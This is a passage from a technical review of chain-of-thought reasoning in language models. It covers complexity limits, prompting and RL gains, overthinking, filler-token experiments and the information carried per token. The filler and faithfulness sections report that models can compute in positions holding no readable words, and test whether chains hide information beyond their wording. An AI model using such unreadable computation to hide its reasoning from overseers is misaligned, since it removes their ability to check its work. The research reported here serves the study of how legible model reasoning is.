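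The proofs also assume that the model never makes a mistake. If a chain has n² tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a million steps. Even with 99.999% accuracy per step, a model that didn't correct its mistakes would get the whole chain right only about once in 22,000 attempts. A result about polynomially long chains is therefore of little practical use for a model that cannot check its own work.

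Models that answer directly also fail to learn some of what they could compute. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, yet the models in the dictionary test by Sinha and colleagues managed only very short lists without written steps. The theorems don't cover the benefit of a chain of thought on problems like this, where a single pass would be enough in principle but the model hasn't learned to use it, and most of the practical benefit may come from such problems.

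### The conjectures behind the proofs

The claim that a linear chain lets a transformer with log n bits of precision do something new depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1. If the two were equal, TC0 circuits could compose any number of permutations, and a transformer would in principle not need the chain for that task. The results on the minimum chain length for some problems in P, and on telling odd counts from even ones with a fixed number of bits, would still hold.

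Whether TC0 equals NC1 was still open in the August 2026 survey. Wide agreement among researchers is now weaker evidence, because several conjectures in complexity theory were refuted that autumn. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of simple conditions needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm is faster than that for large n.

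In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gave slightly faster algorithms for two problems that researchers had thought could not be sped up by this much. One of them, finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, now takes time n^1.9992 instead of about n². The theorems on chain length did not rely on any of these hypotheses, which concern the exact running time of algorithms, not whether a computation fits into fixed depth.

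In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. TC0 and NC1 consist of circuits that work on bits. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not imply a separation between the corresponding classes of these circuits, or provide a technique powerful enough to separate the traditional complexity classes.

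With polynomially long chains of thought, models can solve exactly the problems in P. Such a model can check whether the people in a proposed group in a social network are all friends with one another. Whether it could also find the largest such group in any network depends on whether P equals NP. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof.

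## What prompting and training for written steps have gained

Written steps roughly tripled the scores of the best language models of 2022 on school-level word problems. Wei and colleagues put example problems into the prompt, with either bare answers or worked solutions, and compared the share of GSM8K problems that each model then solved. They tested LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI.

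| Model | Bare answers | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion parameters | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The threshold of around 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues reported was only approximate, since PaLM already gained 20 points at 62 billion. Smaller models often wrote down the wrong step, and extra forward passes are of little use when a model picks the wrong operation. In one problem, the model had to work out how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest version converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

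That threshold was specific to the models of the time. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 open models with at most 35 billion parameters. The one-third of models that gained most from written steps improved by an average of 69 points on GSM8K.

The gain also depended on the problem. The largest PaLM got 94% of one-operation problems right with or without written steps, but on problems that needed several operations, the steps raised its score from 42% to 95%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

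### Which problems benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same division on a much larger scale in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, written steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Even this small difference overstates the benefit of the steps, because writing them takes more computation than answering directly. A fairer comparison would be with several direct answers, combined, that used the same amount of computation.

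Sprague and colleagues saw this pattern again in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

They then split the work into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, which means solving the equations. Written steps helped mainly with execution. This fits the idea that written steps supply serial computation, although an external solver was better at execution. One of their examples of a non-symbolic question asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. To answer, a model has to connect this with a waterfall, and there is no intermediate result to write down.

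### Measuring the gain in current models

Current models often write out steps without being asked, which makes it hard to tell how they would do without any. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from reasoning before its supposedly direct answer. They therefore used two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

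Their 29 models exceeded 16 tokens in 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K, and in the same share on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. About two thirds of these long answers contained actual reasoning, and they were correct nearly as often as full chains of thought. The problem is larger for the strongest model in the study, the commercial Qwen4-Max, which ran with its reasoning mode off. Its gains from written steps, in percentage points, were:

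| Benchmark | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 | 16.2 |

The last column is the better estimate of what written steps add, though starting a model's reply for it and then cutting the reply off can also disrupt the model in other ways. The benefit of written steps has moved to harder problems. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM lost 39 points without steps, while Qwen4-Max lost only six. A strong model can now apparently solve most of these problems with almost no writing, although some may have been in its training data.

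The type of direct answer used as the baseline also affects whether stronger models appear to gain more. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers rose by about one point for each additional point of forced-answer accuracy, but the gain over requested answers hardly rose because the stronger models were already reasoning in those answers.

For the same reason, asking a current model to think step by step is a poor test of the value of its chain of thought. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added this instruction to 198 PhD-level science questions and ran each question 25 times. Models without reasoning training improved by 4.4% to 13.5% on average. Among models with it, o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1% and Gemini Flash 2.5 lost 3.3%. These models also took 20% to 80% longer to answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform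 CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples, which Wei and colleagues relied on, now significantly lower the scores of models trained to reason.

Comparing a model with its built-in reasoning on and off is more informative. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B had an ability score of −0.85 with reasoning off and +0.17 at a medium setting, on a test of 820 problems that combine several kinds of everyday reasoning. On a problem that separates strong from weak models at the standard rate, that difference raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 73%. This comparison is no longer possible for every model. Ariel and colleagues point out that the flagship models of three leading developers don't accept requests with reasoning switched off.

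### How training lengthens the chain

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model to use extra tokens without telling it to. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each of the 16 attempts at a problem gets a score that depends on its reward r:

advantage = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the four correct attempts more probable and the other twelve less so. A limit on how much one update can change these probabilities helps keep training stable, as does a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

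Suppose that in a few attempts the model writes "wait" and checks its work, and that these attempts succeed more often than the others. The tokens that begin a check then become more probable, so the model checks more often on later problems and its chains get longer. Because the whole text gets one score, a useless detour in a correct attempt also becomes more probable. It takes many attempts for training to favor the useful steps over the useless ones.

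Under this formula, if all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So it can learn to use longer chains on a hard problem only if some of its attempts already succeed.

DeepSeek trained its experimental model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each step. Each attempt was capped at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. When the cap rose, accuracy and average length both jumped. This suggests that the shorter cap had been limiting the model, but part of the jump may come from chains that could now reach an answer. Taking the most common answer from several attempts also raised the final score on the AIME 2024 competition from 77.9% to 86.7%. Separate attempts don't make any single chain longer, so this gain came without additional serial depth.

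Trained models also differ from ordinary chat models in what they write. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the two across seven model families. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, and chat models in 3% to 15%. On the benchmarks MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, both planned about equally often. The training seems to teach models to go back over earlier work, which they must do to keep one wrong step from spoiling everything after it.

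The gains again differ by subject. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) cites AIME 2024 scores of 13.4% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, and 83.3% for o1. On the benchmark's own tasks, the reasoning model o3-mini gained least over GPT-4o, or did worse, mostly where the task involved common sense, humour, sarcasm or causation. A larger version of Gemini 2.0 had its smallest gains over a smaller version on much the same tasks, so models may improve slowly on these tasks whatever the developer changes.

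### When longer chains stop helping

Patel and colleagues measured 11 models at several reasoning settings and found diminishing gains from additional tokens. Other studies report that accuracy peaks and then falls as the number of tokens grows. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several of these studies and adds that wrong answers tend to come with longer chains than correct ones. Researchers call this overthinking.

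Much of the decline occurs simply because models write more on problems they find hard. Suppose 100 chains are still unfinished after 2,000 tokens. Half are on easier problems and would give the right answer 80% of the time if stopped there. The other half are on harder problems and would be right 20% of the time, so the average is 50%. By 4,000 tokens, the easier half have finished and the harder half have improved to 35%. Accuracy among the unfinished chains has therefore dropped from 50% to 35%, even though neither group got worse.

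*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found this in real data. Accuracy among unfinished chains fell after about 2,000 tokens, but between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens the chains still running improved by 8.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20 points in one with 7 billion. Chains that hit the token cap also distort the relation between length and accuracy. Across all chains, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens. Among chains that ended by themselves, it fell by 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger, and the 1.1-point drop could be due to chance.

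Another way to control for difficulty is to compare attempts that follow the same plan and differ only in how fully they write it out. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) made this comparison and found that the link between length and error almost disappeared for models trained to reason. In DeepSeek's model, the extra tokens in successful attempts more often tested a value or checked a result. A long chain is useful if it contains such work, while padding neither helps nor hurts.

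Length itself sometimes seems to hurt, since accuracy can fall when researchers allow more reasoning on the same questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what characters in a story believe. Qwen3-8B did better with a cap of 1,500 reasoning tokens than with unlimited reasoning or no reasoning. The best cap was 1,000 tokens for some combinations of model and test and 2,000 for others, so no single cap can be recommended in general. The reasoning setting made little difference for OpenAI's models.

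*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations with letters and found that reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score at recognising palindromes. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on tasks it nearly always got right without it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer, but their accuracy fell on tasks that the researchers had built to cause a decline.

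We would expect losses of this kind if each step carries some risk of error. Past a certain point, another step makes the remaining work only slightly easier but still carries that risk. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) turns this into a theory in which a model solves a problem by choosing among options at each step. The theory predicts that reasoning lowers accuracy when there are few options per step, and that above a threshold, accuracy peaks at an intermediate number of steps. The paper tested the idea on transformers trained on artificial tasks, so the threshold for a real problem is unknown.

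Better models sometimes write less. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens.

### Steps as familiar pieces

There is an explanation for all these gains that doesn't involve additional computation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from the question of what the climate of France's capital is like. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few texts put France's capital and its climate together. A model that first writes "Paris" replaces one unfamiliar inference with two familiar ones. If A affects C only through B, the calculation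 is

P(C | A) = sum over B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Training texts contain A with B and B with C, so the model can estimate both factors on the right, but it has no examples for estimating the left side directly.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, reasoning through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate when the training data only shows neighbouring variables together. The proof puts no limit on the model's computing power. This advantage of written steps therefore does not depend on depth, since even a model with unlimited layers would have to guess about a pair of variables it had never seen together.

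They also trained small transformers with 10 layers on artificial data. Each dataset had 100 binary variables, and each variable depended directly on only a few others. In one condition, each training example contained a small neighbourhood of related variables. They kept certain pairs of variables from appearing together in training, then asked the model to predict one from the other. The predictions were much more accurate when the model wrote out the variables in between, but not when it wrote out the same number of irrelevant ones. Writing out steps did not help substantially when the training examples contained almost all the variables at once. It also did not help when the variables that appeared together had little to do with each other, because the model had no reliable small inferences to combine.

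This explanation and the one based on computation lead to different predictions. If steps help by adding depth, they should matter when a problem needs more operations in a row than the layers provide, regardless of the training data. If they help by breaking a problem into familiar pieces, they should matter even for two easy lookups if the two facts never appeared together in training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested two such lookups in full-sized models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They trained the models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models recalled the single facts well. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they mostly answered correctly if they could write out the intermediate step, but otherwise did no better than chance. When both facts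 appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, the models could answer without writing out the step. The number of layers was the same in all cases, so having too few layers cannot explain the failure.

The results count against a subtler version of the depth explanation, in which the facts sit in the wrong layers. To use Hay's birthplace after finding out that Hay is the spouse, a model must have stored the birthplace in a higher layer than the marriage. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, half the pairs would be in the right order by luck and accuracy should be around 50%, but it was at chance, far below that. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed.

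The strict form of the familiar-pieces explanation is also wrong. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, models could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without writing "Python". They had never seen the two facts together, though they knew who created Python from ordinary training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this skill is hard to learn. The task was to give a person's birth year by way of a second person, without naming the second person. Only the largest transformers in the study, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, got about half the answers right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came in between.

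The familiar-pieces explanation can also account for the small gain on HotpotQA. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, yet written steps added a median of only 0.7 points in the tests by Ariel and colleagues. Those tests put the passages in the prompt, and Balesni and colleagues found that models can combine facts without written steps when the facts appear together in the prompt.

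Gaps in the training data cannot explain the results of Li and colleagues' experiments on composing permutations, however. One model was trained on all the intermediate results and still failed because it could not feed them back in as input, so the written steps must have helped by adding computation. Written steps probably help in both ways on a competition problem, since its solution is a long series of dependent steps and hardly any training text contains the question next to its answer.

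## Whether the words or the extra positions do the work

A model that writes "402" before its answer gains the information in that token and also one more position at which to run all its layers. To measure how much the extra position helps by itself, researchers replace the chain of thought with filler tokens unrelated to the question, such as dots or counting. They also run the opposite test, keeping the chain but changing its words.

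### Early tests with dots

In 2022, Wei and colleagues replaced the worked solutions in their prompts with rows of dots, one dot for each character of the equation that solved the problem. The model then wrote a row of dots before its own answer. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model solved 6.5% of problems when it answered directly, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with a chain of thought. On a task of joining the last letters of two words, it solved 5.8% when it answered directly, 7.2% with dots and 77.5% with a chain of thought.

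In another test, the examples in the prompt gave the worked solution after the answer. The prompt contained the same knowledge, but the model had to answer before writing any steps, and it solved only 6.1% of the GSM8K problems. So the examples did not help just by reminding the model of relevant facts.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested rows of dots longer than an equation, using a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. They replaced the model's chains of thought with filler tokens, up to the length of the longest chain for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

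### Cutting and changing the chain

Lanham and colleagues also cut the model's chains short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of these owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered chain said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

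The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Test | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Gain from the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 3.8 |
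| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

On ARC Easy, the model already got 96% right without a chain, so it had little need for one. More surprisingly, the chain often changed the answer on LogiQA but hardly improved accuracy, which shows that a model can rely on its written steps without benefiting from them. Larger models also relied on the steps less. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

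When another model paraphrased the chains of thought without seeing the question, accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost all the tests. This suggests that the original model used the sentences' meaning and did not encode extra information in their exact wording.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a later version of the dots test, which replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and checks whether the answer stays the same. This tests whether the chain mattered, but it removes the words and the extra positions together, so it can't show which of them the answer depended on.

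Tests on single intermediate values are more precise. Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial tasks and found that the written values causally affected the answer, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) concludes that models doing multi-step arithmetic work out the answer while they write the chain. These tasks resemble AQuA more than ARC Easy, since the model has to calculate something it can't recall.

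### Teaching a model to use dots

The models in the early experiments with dots had not been trained to use filler, so their failures did not prove that filler is useless. Goyal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model to use up to 50 special pause tokens before responding, and it improved on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, as London and Kanade (2025) recount in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Brauer and colleagues add that the results were mixed when Goyal and colleagues introduced the tokens only in fine-tuning.

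Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a problem in which filler should help and trained a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) on it. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each column's sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

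This problem is hard for a single attention layer because it involves triples, and the layer compares positions in pairs. With enough dots, each dot can handle one pair. In one layer, the dot for 73 and 27 adds them to get 90. In the next layer, it searches the list for a string that brings the sum to zero and finds 10. The position that gives the answer then only has to check whether any dot has found a match. No dot needs the result of another, so the model can process them all in parallel.

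The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it failed on longer lists even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only if the training data also included chains of thought listing all the pair sums in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues instead used chains in which each step depended on earlier results, as it usually does in human reasoning, the model did not learn to use the dots.

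### What filler can add in theory

Filler that is fixed in advance adds no depth, so a model with filler can still solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with polynomially many filler tokens it can solve all of them. The proof uses the fact that any problem in TC0 can take the form of a logical formula with a fixed number of variables, where each variable stands for a position in the input. The problem of the three strings, for example, becomes

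there are positions i, j and k such that x_i + x_j + x_k = 0

A formula with k variables over n positions needs n^k filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With three variables and a list of ten strings, that is 1,000 tokens, and the model checks one triple at each. It uses one layer for each level of nesting in the formula. The construction assumes saturated attention and about log n bits of precision. To solve problems outside TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal had to add depth by repeating layers.

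London and Kanade reached the same class by a different route, with one filler token for each gate and each connection of a circuit. Two transformer layers then simulate one layer of gates. They also proved that a model without filler is weaker if it calculates with a fixed number of bits. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can simulate such a model, but AC0, the class below TC0, contains problems that need larger circuits. With filler, the model can solve every problem in AC0. This proof allows different weights for each input length. For models that calculate with log n bits, London and Kanade could not prove that filler adds anything, because nobody has shown that problems in TC0 need large enough circuits.

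These theorems allow enormous amounts of filler. With three variables and an input of 1,000 tokens, the formula method would take a billion filler tokens. A few hundred dots can add far less computation than the theorems allow, but they may still help in a simpler way. A token cannot attend to later ones, so the model processes the first sentence of a problem without using the question at the end. Filler after the question can attend to the whole problem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model with ℓ layers and ℓ × n filler tokens can imitate one in which every token attends to the whole text.

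London and Kanade tested this on telling whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. Without filler, a two-layer transformer's accuracy had fallen to chance at 100 bits. When they let every token attend to the whole string, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and with one pause token per bit it was even higher. However, the model needed extra training signals to learn this. The pause tokens had to predict whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, alternately adding and subtracting these predictions gives the answer. With three 1s, the first three predictions are true, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number is odd. When the researchers trained only on the final answer, no version did better than chance at any length.

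### Filler in recent models

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt found that many ordinary language models now use filler without special training, which these earlier results gave little reason to expect. Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy competition problems and made models answer immediately. Each prompt began with ten example problems with immediate answers. In one condition, the problem was followed by "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to 300. In another, the prompt stated the problem five times.

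| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 300 | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

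With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not reliably gain from either method. Models that do better without reasoning tend to gain more, but nobody has explained why some recent models gain nothing.

The filler's content hardly affected Opus 4.5's score, which was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of mock Latin. A reader suggested that the prompt might simply make the model take the problem more seriously, since it announced extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt then tested a prompt that announced filler but included none, and the score was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither filler nor an announcement. With filler but no announcement, the score was 50.4%, so the gain came from the filler tokens.

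Repeating the problem worked at least as well as counting for most models. This fits the idea that models benefit from processing each token with the whole problem in context, since even the first word of the second copy can attend to the question at the end of the first. But counting also works, so a second reading can't be the whole explanation.

On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%, about twice the gain on competition problems. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the generated problems from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

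Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran similar tests on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. On multiplying two four-digit numbers, counting to 100 raised accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% for Opus 4.5, from 70.6% to 77.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 77.0% to 82.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. GLM-5 did not improve significantly on multiplication or nested arithmetic. GPT-5.5 already got 98.5% and 99.8% right on these tasks with its reasoning switched off, so filler could hardly improve its scores. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic for Opus 4.6, is less certain. Opus 4.6's interface doesn't let researchers insert the start of a reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which answers they measured.

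They also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-235B, which had gained from filler in only a few settings. Reinforcement learning shifted the model toward certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits, and improved its arithmetic. But after training, filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering directly. Training on examples did not teach the skill either. Opus 4.5 therefore probably did not learn to use filler from brief training on a single task.

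### What the model computes during the dots

A higher score does not show what happens at the filler positions. To find out, Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with known intermediate values. In one task, the prompt defines variables with nonsense names. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2 × ab − 21, the model must find 3 × da − 79. Starting from 51, it has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. With filler between the question and the answer, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2.

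Other tasks showed smaller gains. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% at adding a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, but only from 21% to 24% at adding two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of these tasks.

The researchers first measured attention. Without filler, the position that produces the answer gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question and most of the rest to the instructions and examples. With 100 dots as filler, its attention to the question fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 18% went to the dots. The dots in turn attended to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information from the question therefore reached the answer through the dots.

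The logit lens can reveal intermediate values in the hidden states. It applies the calculation that turns the last hidden state into token scores to earlier layers, which often gives a recognisable word or number. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. If the answer was correct, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. If it was wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

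When DeepSeek V3 answered the task with variables correctly, the value of the middle variable (81 in the example) was among the two highest-scoring numbers 82% of the time. The scores were computed only from the hidden states at the dots, combined over layers and positions, without any training or knowledge of the right value.

A value that researchers can read from a hidden state may still play no part in the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values. They replaced the KV cache entries at the dots in one run with those from the other, leaving the entries for the question unchanged. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the possible tokens. The swap changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but to exactly the other problem's answer in only 6%. So the content of the dots affects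 the answer, but the model also relies on other information, presumably because it can still read the question directly.

With two added facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where they could most often read the first number produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots. The other 41 positions had little effect.

With the dots, the values appeared in deeper and deeper layers, in the same order as when the model answered directly, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, so the computation at the dots did not look like a hidden chain of thought. This comparison covers one task, but the theory predicts the result, since information at the dots can only move up through the layers. The variable task takes four operations, which fit within DeepSeek V3's 61 layers, so filler could double the score without adding depth.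 The extra positions probably help the model find and combine the values in a single pass through the layers.

### Gains that involve no extra computation

Filler may help partly for reasons unrelated to working on the problem. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes before the question, where the slashes can't attend to it. All six models still improved. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics, for example, went from 72.3% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Shi and colleagues trace the improvement to the first layer, where the slashes take up a little attention. This slightly shifts the numbers passed to the feed-forward network, so fewer of its activations end up close to zero. Shi and colleagues got similar gains without adding any tokens when they directly moved some near-zero activations further from zero.

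This can't explain the results of Brauer and colleagues, where filler helped only when it came after the question, and its content depended on the problem. It may explain some of the others. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, Qwen3-235B still gained on multiplication in prompts without examples, even though no computation on the question could have taken place at the filler positions. The kinds of filler that helped this model most without examples hurt it when the prompt included ten examples, and vice versa, which is hard to explain if filler only provides extra positions for computation. Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because the model stopped giving short answers.

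Results for small models conflict. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found that their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained most from filler, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. In Greenblatt's tests, weaker models gained little or nothing. But Jang and colleagues used no example problems, and 12.4 points was the best result among many combinations of filler type and length. A small model may also have trouble with the answer format, and a row of spaces or dots before "Answer:" could help with that. I therefore put less weight on this gain than on the transplant experiments.

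### The share that positions explain

On Greenblatt's competition problems, written reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 45.4 percentage points, while counting to 300 raised it by 5.8, about 13% as much. Longer counts did not close the gap, with accuracy at 51.5% for counting to 1,000 and 50.2% for counting to 3,000. For LaMDA in 2022, filler produced none of the gain that written reasoning did. Since some of the gain from filler may come from shifted activations, 13% is better read as a rough upper limit on what empty positions contribute for Opus 4.5 on these problems.

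The other 87% depends on the words the model writes. A written result both adds serial depth and breaks the problem into familiar pieces, and filler experiments can't separate these two effects. The split between words and positions is also inexact, because a position that holds a useful word may help later steps more than one that holds a dot.

The extra positions probably account for a larger share of the gain on short problems. In the task with four operations, filler dots alone added 30 points to DeepSeek V3's score. When the model has to follow a table through 500 rows, filler should add almost nothing, because the dots cannot pass a result back to the first layer.

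## The token bottleneck: what passes from one step to the next

A written word, unlike a filler dot, can carry a result back to the model's first layer. The usual objection to chains of thought is that one word carries very little of what the model computed to choose it.

### Counting the bits

The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* takes the standard form of this objection from AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token can convey at most

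log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A token takes up about as many bits as a single number in a 16-bit format, while the residual stream at each position consists of thousands of numbers. A hidden state with 4,096 of them takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token.

A 20-digit number is one of 10²⁰ possibilities, so it takes 66.4 bits to specify. Even if the vocabulary consisted only of the 100,000 five-digit groups, the model would need four tokens, and therefore four forward passes, to write the number. With three-digit groups, it would need seven. In terms of storage alone, one hidden state has room for 986 such numbers.

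The essay says information is lost in two stages, first when the model turns the hidden state into probabilities and then when it samples one token. Nearly all of the loss happens in the second stage. The model calculates 100,000 scores from the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so someone with the exact scores could usually recover the hidden state, apart from its overall scale.

### How much a reasoning token tells

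A token carries the full 16.6 bits only if all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. In general, the average information in the choice is the entropy of the probabilities:

H = − sum over all tokens of p × log₂ p

If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is zero. If two tokens are equally likely, it is one bit.

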